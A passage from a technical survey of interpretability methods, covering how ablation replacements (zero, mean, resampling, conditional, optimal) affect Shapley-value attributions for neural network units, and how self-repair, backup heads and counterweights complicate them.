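An estimator can also choose each coalition based on earlier results. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses a proxy that also provides uncertainty estimates, and measures the pair of complementary coalitions that is expected to reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values the most. An earlier version could take hours or days to make these choices, and *ShapleyOG* makes the calculation up to 1,634 times faster. Given equal total time, it outperforms non-adaptive methods if one evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough.

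At 100 evaluations per player, Mixtral's 256 experts would need 25,600 evaluations, a tenth as many as Dixit and colleagues used. The accuracy may not carry over, because the players in these 2026 comparisons were mostly words, image patches and columns of data tables, not internal units. Fumagalli and colleagues also found that interactions among five or more players were strong in both neural networks they tested, though negligible in most of their tree models.

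## Removal: what replaces a unit that has been taken out

Every ablation replaces a unit's activation with another value, because the next layer cannot compute its sums if an input is missing.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing attribution methods differ in only three choices: how they remove part of the input, which behavior of the model they measure, and how they turn the results into scores. Any combination of the three is possible. For instance, KernelSHAP replaces missing inputs with values from other examples, measures one prediction and calculates Shapley values. The older permutation test uses the same kind of replacement, but it measures the loss over a whole dataset and removes one input at a time. The three choices also apply to removing internal units, such as the filters in Neuron Shapley.

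Covert and colleagues generally expect the result of a removal to depend only on the parts left intact, so two inputs that agree on those parts should give the same result. Blurring part of a photograph fails this test because large shapes, such as mountains, show through. Some studies of language models add random noise to an activation, which also fails because the noisy activation still carries information about the input.

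A researcher could instead train a separate network for every coalition, which would show what a network can learn without a unit rather than what the existing network does with it.

### The replacement operations

The formulas are simplest for the units of a single layer. Let $h(x)$ be their activations on input $x$, where $h_S$ are the activations of the intact units and $h_{\bar S}$ are those of the removed units. Let $f$ be the payoff that the later layers produce from a full set of activations, and let $X'$ be another input drawn at random from a dataset.

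| Operation | Payoff $V(S)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $f(h_S(x),\,0)$ | What happens if the removed units output nothing? |
| Mean ablation | $f(h_S(x),\,\mathbb{E}[h_{\bar S}(X')])$ | What happens if they output their average on every input? |
| Resampling | $\mathbb{E}\,[f(h_S(x),\,h_{\bar S}(X'))]$ | What happens if they respond to some other input? |
| Counterfactual ablation | $f(h_S(x),\,h_{\bar S}(\pi(x)))$ | What happens if they respond to $\pi(x)$, a copy of the input with one detail changed? |
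| Conditional replacement | $\mathbb{E}\,[f(h(X')) \mid h_S(X')=h_S(x)]$ | What payoff would one expect, knowing only the intact activations? |
| Optimal ablation | $f(h_S(x),\,a^*)$ | How well can the network do if these units carry no information about the input? |

In the last row, $a^*$ is the constant that does the least damage on average. When a coalition covers several layers, the intact units in later layers recompute their activations from the altered ones.

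Zero ablation needs no data. It switches off a neuron that outputs zero when inactive, and it stops an attention head from adding anything to the residual stream. Mean ablation keeps a unit's average contribution and removes only its variation across inputs.

Mean ablation averages a unit's activations before the later layers run, while resampling averages the payoffs afterward. Suppose a unit's activation is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the later layers use only its square. The average activation is 0, so mean ablation changes the square to 0, although it is 1 on every input. Resampling always inserts +1 or −1, so the square stays at 1. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama show a real neuron, in the language model RoBERTa, whose activation distribution has two peaks, neither at zero. They propose replacing a neuron's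 activation with its most common value, which they call peak ablation.

When resampling several units at once, the experimenter can copy all the replacement values from one other input or take each from a different input. Only the first option keeps the removed units consistent with one another.

Counterfactual ablation is the most targeted operation. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the altered copy is the same sentence with different names. Replacing a head's activation with its value on the copy removes the head's information about the names but keeps its information about the rest of the sentence. However, someone has to design suitable copies for each task, and many general behaviors have no obvious copy.

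### A product of two activations

Suppose the payoff is the product $h_1 h_2$ and the activations are (2, 3), so the intact network's payoff is 6. The first three baselines in the table below could be zero, a dataset average, and the activations on another input, all of which sound reasonable. The fourth is another possible average.

| Baseline | Neither intact | Only unit 1 | Only unit 2 | Both | Score of unit 1 | Score of unit 2 |
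|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | 2 | 12 | 6 | −4 | 6 |

For any baseline $(b_1, b_2)$, the scores are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(h_1-b_1)(h_2+b_2),\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(h_2-b_2)(h_1+b_1)$$

Unit 2 scores 0 in the third row because its activation equals its baseline, so replacing it changes nothing. This would happen in any network, however much the network relies on the unit. Unit 1's score is negative in the fourth row because its activation of 2 is below the baseline of 4. The two scores add up to 6, 5, 3 and 2 in the four rows because the payoff with both units ablated changes with the baseline. Scores from different baselines are therefore shares of different totals.

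In the same example, mean ablation and resampling can give different scores. Suppose the dataset contains two other inputs, with activations (0, 0) and (2, 2). Their average is (1, 1), so mean ablation gives scores of 2 and 3. If the experimenter takes both replacements from the same input, each score is an average over the two possible baselines. The scores are 3 and 3 with baseline (0, 0), and 0 and 2 with baseline (2, 2), so the averages are 1.5 and 2.5. If the experimenter draws a separate input for each replacement, the scores are 2 and 3 again, because the average product of two independent numbers is the product of their averages.

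### Marginal or conditional replacement

Resampling draws the replacement independently of the intact units' activations. Statisticians call this drawing from the marginal distribution, a term unrelated to a player's marginal contribution. Conditional replacement draws only from inputs on which the intact units have the same activations as on the current input. The two methods give the same result when the units are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the Shapley values generally differ when the units are correlated.

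The dispute over what should replace a removed unit began with inputs, and the early literature was inconsistent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP samples from the marginal distribution. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) lists published support for both versions, calling the conditional one observational and the marginal one interventional.

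An example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows what is at stake. Translated to internal units, it has two units that are each either on (1) or off (0), and the output is simply unit 1's activation. The network never uses unit 2. Suppose that each unit is on for half of all inputs and that the two agree 90% of the time. On an input where both are on, the payoffs are:

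| Intact units | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only unit 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only unit 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Scores of units 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.2 |

The conditional method gives unit 2 two fifths of the credit because unit 2's activation helps predict unit 1's. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes this as a failure of the dummy property, another name for the null-player axiom. Strictly speaking, the Shapley value still satisfies the axiom, since unit 2 changes the payoff in the conditional game, but that game no longer matches what the network uses.

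Some researchers want this kind of indirect credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites work on detecting unfair models, where one input may stand in for another, as a neighborhood can for race. Covert and colleagues defend conditional replacement more generally, arguing that it is the only kind consistent with the axioms of probability. In the table, for example, the output is 1 on 90% of the inputs where unit 2 is on, so the right prediction from unit 2 alone is 0.9, and the marginal method's 0.5 is a poor one.

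But if someone intervened to switch unit 2 on, the average output would be 0.5. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that marginal averaging matches the "do-operator", the standard notation for an intervention that sets a variable to a chosen value. It concludes that conditional replacement is fundamentally flawed for correlated inputs. That conclusion holds if the aim is to find out which units the network uses, but it goes too far if the aim is to measure what we can infer about the output from a unit's activation.

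Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional replacement a catch-22. Marginal replacement gives the model combinations of values that would never occur in practice. Conditional replacement needs a separate distribution for every coalition, and adding a redundant player changes the scores. For example, suppose A and B are independent units, each on for half of all inputs, and the output is their product. On an input where both are on, each scores 0.375. Under conditional replacement, adding a unit C that always equals B but that the network ignores raises A's score to 0.417 and gives B and C 0.167 each. Under marginal replacement, C scores 0 and the other two keep their scores.

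Conditional replacement has a further problem inside a network, because earlier units determine later ones. If everything that feeds into a neuron is intact, its activation can only take the value it already has. Conditional replacement then changes nothing, so the neuron's leave-one-out effect is zero, even if the whole output depends on it. This method therefore suits questions about what information activations contain, but researchers who want to know what a network uses have good reason to prefer one of the other operations.

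### The loss-minimizing constant

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask how well the network could possibly have performed on a task without this unit. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the current input that the later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the network treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the unit's information matters.

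To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation of unit $A$ with the constant that makes the ablated network's outputs as close as possible to the original ones:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\,L\bigl(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\bigr)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact network's output, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with $A$'s activation set to $a$, and $L$ measures the difference. The constant has no closed-form solution, so it is optimized by gradient descent, starting from the average activation.

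No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than the constant $a^*$. If the replacement is random but independent of the input, its expected loss is an average of the expected losses for the constants it might take. That average cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses, and no constant has a lower expected loss than $a^*$. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from unrelated inputs all use replacements that are independent of the input, so any loss they cause beyond that of $a^*$ must come from spoofing.

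Li and Janson compared the operations on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the task with the two names. The second column below shows the loss from optimal ablation relative to the loss from each other operation, for the median head or MLP.

| Operation | Loss from optimal ablation, relative to this one | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.1% | 0.590 |
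| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean ablation | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal ablation | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual ablation | 88.9% | 1 |

By this measure, two thirds of the loss that mean ablation causes for a typical component is not due to missing information. The second column would favor optimal ablation on any network, because the method minimizes this loss. The third column is more independent evidence, because it compares each method's ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which changes only the names and so should cause relatively little spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking is the most similar. However, the comparison covers only one task and one small model, and counterfactual ablation is itself imperfect.

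A constant can also perform part of the unit's function, because it can carry information about the task even though it carries none about the particular input. If the right answer to every prompt in the dataset were "John", the best constant might favor "John", and the unit that supplies the name would look unnecessary. Average activations have the same weakness.

For Shapley values, the main difficulty is that the best constant for one unit depends on which others are missing. The earlier example, the product of two activations, shows this on a dataset of two inputs, (0, 0) and (2, 2), whose outputs are 0 and 4. If only unit 1 is missing, the best constant is 2, because it gives the right output on both inputs. By symmetry, the same is true of unit 2. If both are missing, the output is the same for every input, and the best output is 2, halfway between 0 and 4, with a mean squared error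 of 4. Replacing both units with 2 gives an output of 4 and an error of 8. Replacing both with their average activation, 1, gives a lower error of 5.

A faithful Shapley calculation would therefore need a new optimization for every coalition, and the Mixtral experiment had about 256,000 coalitions. Li and Janson had the same problem when searching for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to perform a task. They could not optimize the constants for every candidate circuit, so they used search methods that adjust the circuit and the constants together.

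### How much the choice matters in practice

A simple model helps in reading the experiments. Suppose the payoff changes one for one with a unit's activation, which has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the dataset. The average squared change in the payoff is then:

- $\sigma^2$ for mean ablation
- $\sigma^2+\mu^2$ for zero ablation
- $2\sigma^2$ for resampling, because two independent draws differ by twice the variance on average

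Zero and mean ablation should give similar results when a unit's average activation is near zero. Resampling should do more damage than mean ablation, even if the network handles every replacement equally well.

Pochinkov and colleagues found results that fit this pattern. They ablated a random half of the attention neurons in four models and measured how often each model's top answer was right. The neurons were the values inside attention heads just before the final weight matrix, and most had distributions centered on zero. For the three language models, the resampled activations came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, and the table gives the range over these sources. For the vision transformer, ViT, the resampled activations came from random pixels.

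| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1% | 44.5% | 42.4% | 41.8% | 26.0–29.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 17.9–27.0% |
| RoBERTa | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 16.1–24.8% |
| ViT | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |

The three constants give similar results, and their order changes as more neurons are ablated. With 90% ablated, replacing neurons with zero gives RoBERTa the highest accuracy. Resampling is much more harmful in the language models, though drawing replacements from random text is a harsh form of resampling. These results matter for Shapley values because they depend partly on networks with half or more of their units ablated.

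In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) directly compare zero and mean ablation. For each of 67 grammatical constructions, they ranked the coordinates of the residual stream by how much their size differed between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated the top 1% and tested whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the seven language models, 0.766 in Gemma, and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL.

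The mean activations explain much of this. In the five models with very high correlations, they were about 0.0001 or less, so the two operations inserted almost the same number. The agreement in those models is therefore weak evidence that conclusions would hold under a substantially different baseline. GPT-2 XL is a more informative test because its mean activations were often far from zero, and its results agreed much less.

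Switching from zero to mean ablation also affected the control experiment. With zero ablation, removing the selected coordinates reduced accuracy by 7.61% on average across the seven models, compared with 1.68% for random ones. With mean ablation, the figures were 7.88% and 5.82%. The effect of removing the selected coordinates barely changed, but removing random ones reduced accuracy much more than before, so the gap shrank from about 6 points to 2.

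Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, report more reassuring results for larger sets of units. Across five models and six tasks, they found that circuits made of attention heads and MLPs recur across examples but are not task-specific, while circuits made of individual neurons are more task-specific but recur less. They first replaced removed units with zeros, a choice they acknowledge is arbitrary, and then repeated the main experiments using averages from altered prompts.

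For circuits of heads and MLPs, the drops in accuracy under the two operations had a correlation of 0.97. For neuron circuits, it was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on which of two attribution methods had selected the neurons, and it rose to between 0.91 and 0.98 when they kept only neurons that recurred in at least 75% of examples. They also calculated how much more accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit rather than another task's:

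| Circuit and selection method | Extra loss, zero ablation | Extra loss, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLPs, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The contrast between the two kinds of circuit easily holds when the replacement changes. But this contrast is between groups of units, so it doesn't show that the ranking of individual units would stay the same. Some results did change. In Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, the extra accuracy lost by ablating the relevance-patching neurons instead of random ones fell from 49% to 36% of the intact accuracy.

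Guo, Du and Chen (2026) report a much larger disagreement in *Beyond Importance*, where they compare zero ablation with a form of resampling they call swapping. They divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP in each of its 12 layers, and tested them on recalling facts. For each prompt, they picked a donor prompt from the ten most similar in difficulty and in how much each layer contributed to the answer. They then replaced one group's activation at the last token with the donor's. In one case, the model was completing "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", and the first layer's MLP activation was replaced with the one from "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The right answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th.

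The payoff $Y$ was the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and the score of a group $g$ was

$$ST(g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[(Y-Y_g)^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y_g$ is the payoff after the intervention. Swapping put the first layer's MLP in first place among the 24 groups. Zero ablation put it 9th, direct logit attribution 11th and a gradient-based estimate 13th. Guo and colleagues conclude that this MLP transports content, so wrong content does more harm than none.

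The jump from 9th to 1st overstates the effect of the replacement, because the summary statistic probably changed too. An appendix describes a zero-ablation ranking based on the average drop in the payoff, in which a rise on one prompt cancels a fall on another. The swap score squares every change, so nothing cancels. When Guo and colleagues applied the squared score to mean ablation, the same MLP again came first, with 0.103 against 0.027 for the runner-up. On the same pairs of prompts, its score was 0.170 for swapping and about 0.078 for zero ablation. The linear model predicts that resampling will score twice as high as mean ablation even if the unit has no special role, and here the ratio is only 1.65. The model doesn't explain why zero ablation scored lower than mean ablation, which suggests that the later layers respond non-linearly.

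A swap removes only the information on which the two prompts differ, so comparing different donors helps show what information a unit carries. Swapping the first MLP scored 0.214 when donor and recipient shared neither the subject nor the relation, such as who owns a company. The score was 0.172 when they shared the subject but only 0.081 when they shared the relation, so the MLP mainly carries information about the relation. For the attention heads of the tenth layer, sharing the subject reduced the score most, from 0.067 to 0.014.

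Guo and colleagues also tested which ranking better identifies groups that are enough to do the task. They kept the top groups from each ranking and set all others to zero at the last token. The intact model was right 91.2% of the time.

| Groups kept | Swap ranking | Zero-ablation ranking | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 57.4% | 59.5% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 78.0% | 63.1% |
| 8 | 81.6% | 81.4% | 67.7% |

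The swap ranking was clearly better for two groups, but not for four or eight. How the operations compare also depends on the task. On the task with the two names, zeroing the first MLP did more harm than swapping it.

### Whether any baseline is neutral

Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey of input attribution that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and ask authors to report the baseline along with the scores. Path methods such as integrated gradients have the same problem because they need a starting point.

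The effect of replacing a unit's activation with zero depends on the activation's offset, which is arbitrary. If we add 5 to a neuron's output and adjust the next layer's bias to compensate, the network's output stays the same for every input. But setting the neuron to zero now has the same effect as setting it to −5 in the original network, so its score can change. Average, resampled and optimal values shift along with the activation, so they give the same scores as before. Zero is easier to defend for the latents of a sparse autoencoder because they are inactive on most inputs, although the experimenter must still decide how to handle the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

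Replacements taken from data avoid this problem, but they make a unit's score depend on the dataset. A unit that detects English text has nearly the same activation on every English prompt. If the dataset contains only English, mean ablation and resampling barely change its activation, and it scores close to zero. If half of the prompts are in French, the same unit may score highly on the same English sentence. The English-only dataset is right for studying how the model tells one English sentence from another, and the mixed dataset is right for studying how it recognizes the language.

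A neutral value must carry no information about the input and must also be a value that the later layers normally receive. Some units have no such value. For example, if a unit is always +1 or −1, depending on the kind of input, then 0 favors neither kind, but the later layers never normally receive it. They do normally receive +1 and −1, but each indicates one kind of input.

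## Unusual states and compensating units

A Shapley score is an average over many ablated versions of a network, most of them missing a large share of their units. Training shapes how the network handles its usual activations, but doesn't prepare it for the combinations that arise when half of its units are missing. The remaining units also respond to each removal, and sometimes compensate for it, which hides its effect.

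### The weight on damaged networks

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight because a unit is equally likely to take any place in a random order. In symbols,

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\bar\Delta_i(s)$$

where $\bar\Delta_i(s)$ is unit $i$'s average marginal contribution to coalitions of $s$ other units. About half of the score comes from networks that lack at least half of their units. The leave-one-out effect, the only term measured with everything else intact, has a weight of $1/n$. For the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, that is less than 0.01%.

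Ghorbani and Zou avoided most of the damaged networks by truncating each ordering at an accuracy threshold. For Inception-v3, this threshold is 20% in one appendix of their paper and 10% in another. At 20%, up to 20 of the network's 74 points of accuracy are not credited to any filter, so the scores no longer add up to the full payoff.

Ghorbani and Zou's smaller network, SqueezeNet, shows what can go wrong without a threshold. It classified faces by gender, and 60% of the test images belonged to one class. A broken network that always gives the same answer is therefore right either 60% or 40% of the time. As Ghorbani and Zou removed filters, accuracy at one point dropped sharply from 60% to 40%. The filter removed at such a moment appears to contribute 20 percentage points, although the network can no longer distinguish the two classes. They set the threshold for SqueezeNet at 60%, about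 where these jumps begin.

Other networks have no such clear breaking point. The four transformers that Pochinkov and colleagues tested kept more than half of their accuracy with a random half of the attention neurons each fixed at its average activation. With 90% fixed, the three language models were still right 10% to 13% of the time, while the vision transformer's accuracy fell to 0.2%. A cut-off that suits one of these models would discard real contributions in another.

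### Lost information and abnormal activations

Ablation damages a network through what Li and Janson call deletion, the loss of information, and spoofing, the introduction of misleading or abnormal activations. When they measured single components, spoofing accounted for most of the loss from mean ablation. For whole circuits, they found that replacing activations with optimal constants does much less damage than even counterfactual ablation, although the constants carry no information about the input.

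Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tried to separate the two sources with a control. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the image as a sequence. Mean-ablating a block is equivalent to adding a vector to the residual stream, equal to the block's average output minus its actual output. The control adds the same vector with its entries shuffled, so the disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place but is unrelated to what the block computed.

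They ran both versions on 50,000 images, with ten shuffles per block, and compared MambaVision with two image classifiers that have attention blocks but no Mamba blocks. The last column below shows the typical difference between real and shuffled damage as a fraction of the real damage, so 0 means shuffling makes no difference.

| Network | Average accuracy lost per ablated block | Difference due to shuffling |
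|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 points | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 points | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 points | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, a meaningless disturbance of the same size does nearly as much damage as the ablation. The high figure for DeiT-Small is harder to interpret because the measure counts differences in both directions. In that network's first layer, the real ablation causes a loss of 1.4 points and the shuffled one a loss of 10.1, so shuffling can itself produce a very abnormal activation. The control also leaves the block's original output in the stream and adds noise to it. Equal damage therefore shows that the size and location of a disturbance are enough to explain the loss, but the later layers may still have lost information.

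Removing many blocks at once gave a different result. Without its six attention blocks, MambaVision-T lost 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the six separate losses. Without its six Mamba blocks, it lost 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum. Shuffled disturbances to the same blocks caused losses of only 7.8 and 1.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia shuffled the blocks within a stage in the same way so that the disturbances still reinforced one another. The missing content mattered much more when a whole group was gone. This supports scores built from many ablations, since ablating one block at a time would have missed most of this effect.

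An ablation can also leave behind the information it was supposed to remove. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some quantity from the activations, and then ablate the direction the probe uses. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe after the ablation, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case tested, so the quantity was still present in other directions. Jiang also removed readable directions one after another and compared the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size. Representations that had seemed to play no role accounted for most of the task performance under this test.

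Some conclusions hold despite these problems. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero, mean and counterfactual ablation in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Ablating a domain's own neurons reduced accuracy more than ablating neurons from outside it, in every domain and with all three methods. As with Li and Subramani's circuits, though, this compares groups rather than single units.

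### How researchers discovered self-repair

The best-known example of self-repair is in GPT-2 small, on the task with the two names. In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified three attention heads, called name movers, that write the right name into the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing these heads reduces the logit difference between the right name and the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensate for much of the loss, with their direct contribution to the difference rising from 0.57 to 1.68.

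In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of this self-repair to normalization, which enlarges the remaining contributions when the residual stream shrinks. They traced another part to neurons that counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

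### Credit for a dormant backup

Suppose a network has a primary unit A and a backup B. The payoff is 1 whenever A is intact, with or without B. It is 0.7 when only B is intact and 0 when neither is.

| Unit | Contribution if added first | Contribution if added second | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

The argument for the Shapley value is that it reveals B's role. Someone who relied on leave-one-out effects to remove this behavior from the network would delete A and find that 70% of the behavior was still there. From B's Shapley value of 0.35, they could have seen that some of the behavior could remain after deleting A.

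The objection to this attribution is that B did nothing on this input. Deleting B would have left the output unchanged, and A alone was enough to produce the whole payoff, yet A gets only 0.65. B's credit comes entirely from its effect when A is removed, but A was present when the network produced this output. The Shapley values would also be 0.65 and 0.35 if both units were active and independently added those amounts to the payoff.

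Extra backups make this worse. With $k$ backups, any one of which can restore 0.7, A's Shapley value is $0.3+0.7/(k+1)$. It falls to 0.53 with two backups and 0.38 with eight, although A's computation on the input is the same.

The Shapley value is therefore a reasonable guide to which units could support a behavior, but a poor guide to which units produced a particular answer. It helps to also report leave-one-out effects, which are 0.65 and 0.35 in the network where both units are active, but 0.3 and 0 here. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that importance is not a property of a unit alone when the effect of removing it depends on what else is present.

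A small leave-one-out effect doesn't prove that another unit compensated for the missing one. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that redundancy can produce the same pattern without any repair. For example, suppose two units don't affect each other, and a network answers "yes" when the sum of their activations, plus 1, is positive. On one input both activations are −2, so the total is −3 and the answer is "no". Setting either activation to zero gives −1, which is still "no", so both units seem dispensable. On another input both activations are +2. Copying either one into the first input's run raises the total to +1 and changes the answer to "yes", so each unit now seems decisive.

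### Conditional Co-Ablation

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single units in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a useless unit. Their proof uses a network with a primary set of units, a backup $b$ and an irrelevant unit. The logits are

$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\bigl[q+(1-q)\,a_b\bigr]\,w$$

where $w$ is the contribution that the primary set normally makes, $q$ is 1 if that set is intact and 0 if it is removed, and $a_b$ is the backup's activation. Both $b$ and the irrelevant unit have an activation of 1. While $q=1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating the backup has no effect, and the gradient with respect to its activation is zero. The same is true of the irrelevant unit, so every score based on activations, gradients or leave-one-out effects treats the two alike. Once the primary set is gone, the bracket equals $a_b$ and the whole contribution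 depends on the backup.

The proof doesn't apply to Shapley values, because they also average over coalitions without the primary set. If the payoff is the size of the bracket and the primary set counts as one player, the primary set and the backup each have a Shapley value of 1/2, and the irrelevant unit has a value of 0.

Conditional Co-Ablation (CoAx) tests for backups directly. The researcher chooses a primary set $P$ and ablates each candidate unit $u$ twice, once with $P$ intact and once with $P$ removed. The score is the growth in the candidate's effect:

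$$\mathrm{comp}_u(P)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(z_P-z_{P\cup\{u\}})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(z_{\emptyset}-z_{\{u\}})\bigr]$$

Here $z_M$ is the vector of logits with the units in $M$ ablated, and the variance is taken over all next tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. A unit that has the same effect in both conditions scores zero. The change in the candidate's effect on the logits combines all the candidate's interactions with the members of $P$, including those among three or more units, so they don't have to be measured one by one. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one GPU.

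The main test was to find the eight known backup heads among the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers. Each result below is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133, so 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking method | State of the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact | 0.665 |
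| Size of ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| CoAx | Both, compared | 0.941 |

Two controls support this result. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at a similar depth whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. When the 16 best matches were used in turn as the primary set, CoAx averaged only 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Holding the normalization divisors constant raised the original score to 0.983, which rules out rescaling as the source of the signal.

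They also tested whether the heads CoAx found produce the repair. They removed the name movers and froze CoAx's top eight heads at their activations from the intact network, so these heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they instead froze the eight known backups and 0.27 when they froze eight random heads.

The evidence from other settings is weaker. CoAx scores correlated positively with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, Gong and colleagues used CoAx to complete a circuit of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in the text. The heads CoAx chose beat random heads in all eight models but beat the next-strongest induction heads in only five. Unlike Shapley values, CoAx also needs a primary set to start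 from.

### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair comes from units that always counteract an important unit's signal, rather than from a reaction to damage. In their account, this counteraction is proportional to the signal's strength, so it weakens when an ablation weakens the signal. The payoff then falls by less than the important unit had contributed, even though no other unit has taken over its function.

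A small game shows how a counterweight differs from a backup. Suppose unit C alone gives a payoff of 1, and a counterweight W subtracts 0.4 if C is intact and does nothing otherwise. Removing C from the intact network lowers the payoff by only 0.6, as if another unit had made up the other 0.4. The Shapley values are 0.8 for C and −0.2 for W, whereas the backup B scored +0.35, so in this simple case the sign distinguishes a counterweight from a backup.

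To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The experimenters set the core to a series of doses $\lambda$:

$$a(\lambda)=\frac{a+a'}{2}+\lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}$$

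where $a$ is the neuron's activation on the current statement and $a'$ is its activation on the partner. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the partner's activation.

Standard ablations also correspond to doses, but the experimenter doesn't choose the dose. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, replacing it with zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, well beyond the value that indicates "false". On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the right signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation gives a dose that is close to 0 on average but can be far from 0 for particular pairs.

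Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right verdict at each dose. Most of these units were neurons and attention directions that promote or suppress words about truth. They modeled the contribution of unit $r$ as a straight line, $E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$. A counterweight has a negative slope, so its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, 52 of which were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the half doses, depending on the model. Interpolating between neighboring measurements predicted the half doses better, so the evidence favors a gradual response over a sudden switch but doesn't show that the response is exactly linear.

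On true statements, for example, one Gemma neuron's fitted contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 with the core's signal removed and +0.40 with the signal reversed. With the signal removed, the neuron still opposes the right verdict, but less strongly. The same is true of the example units from the other three models, so calling these units backups would be misleading.

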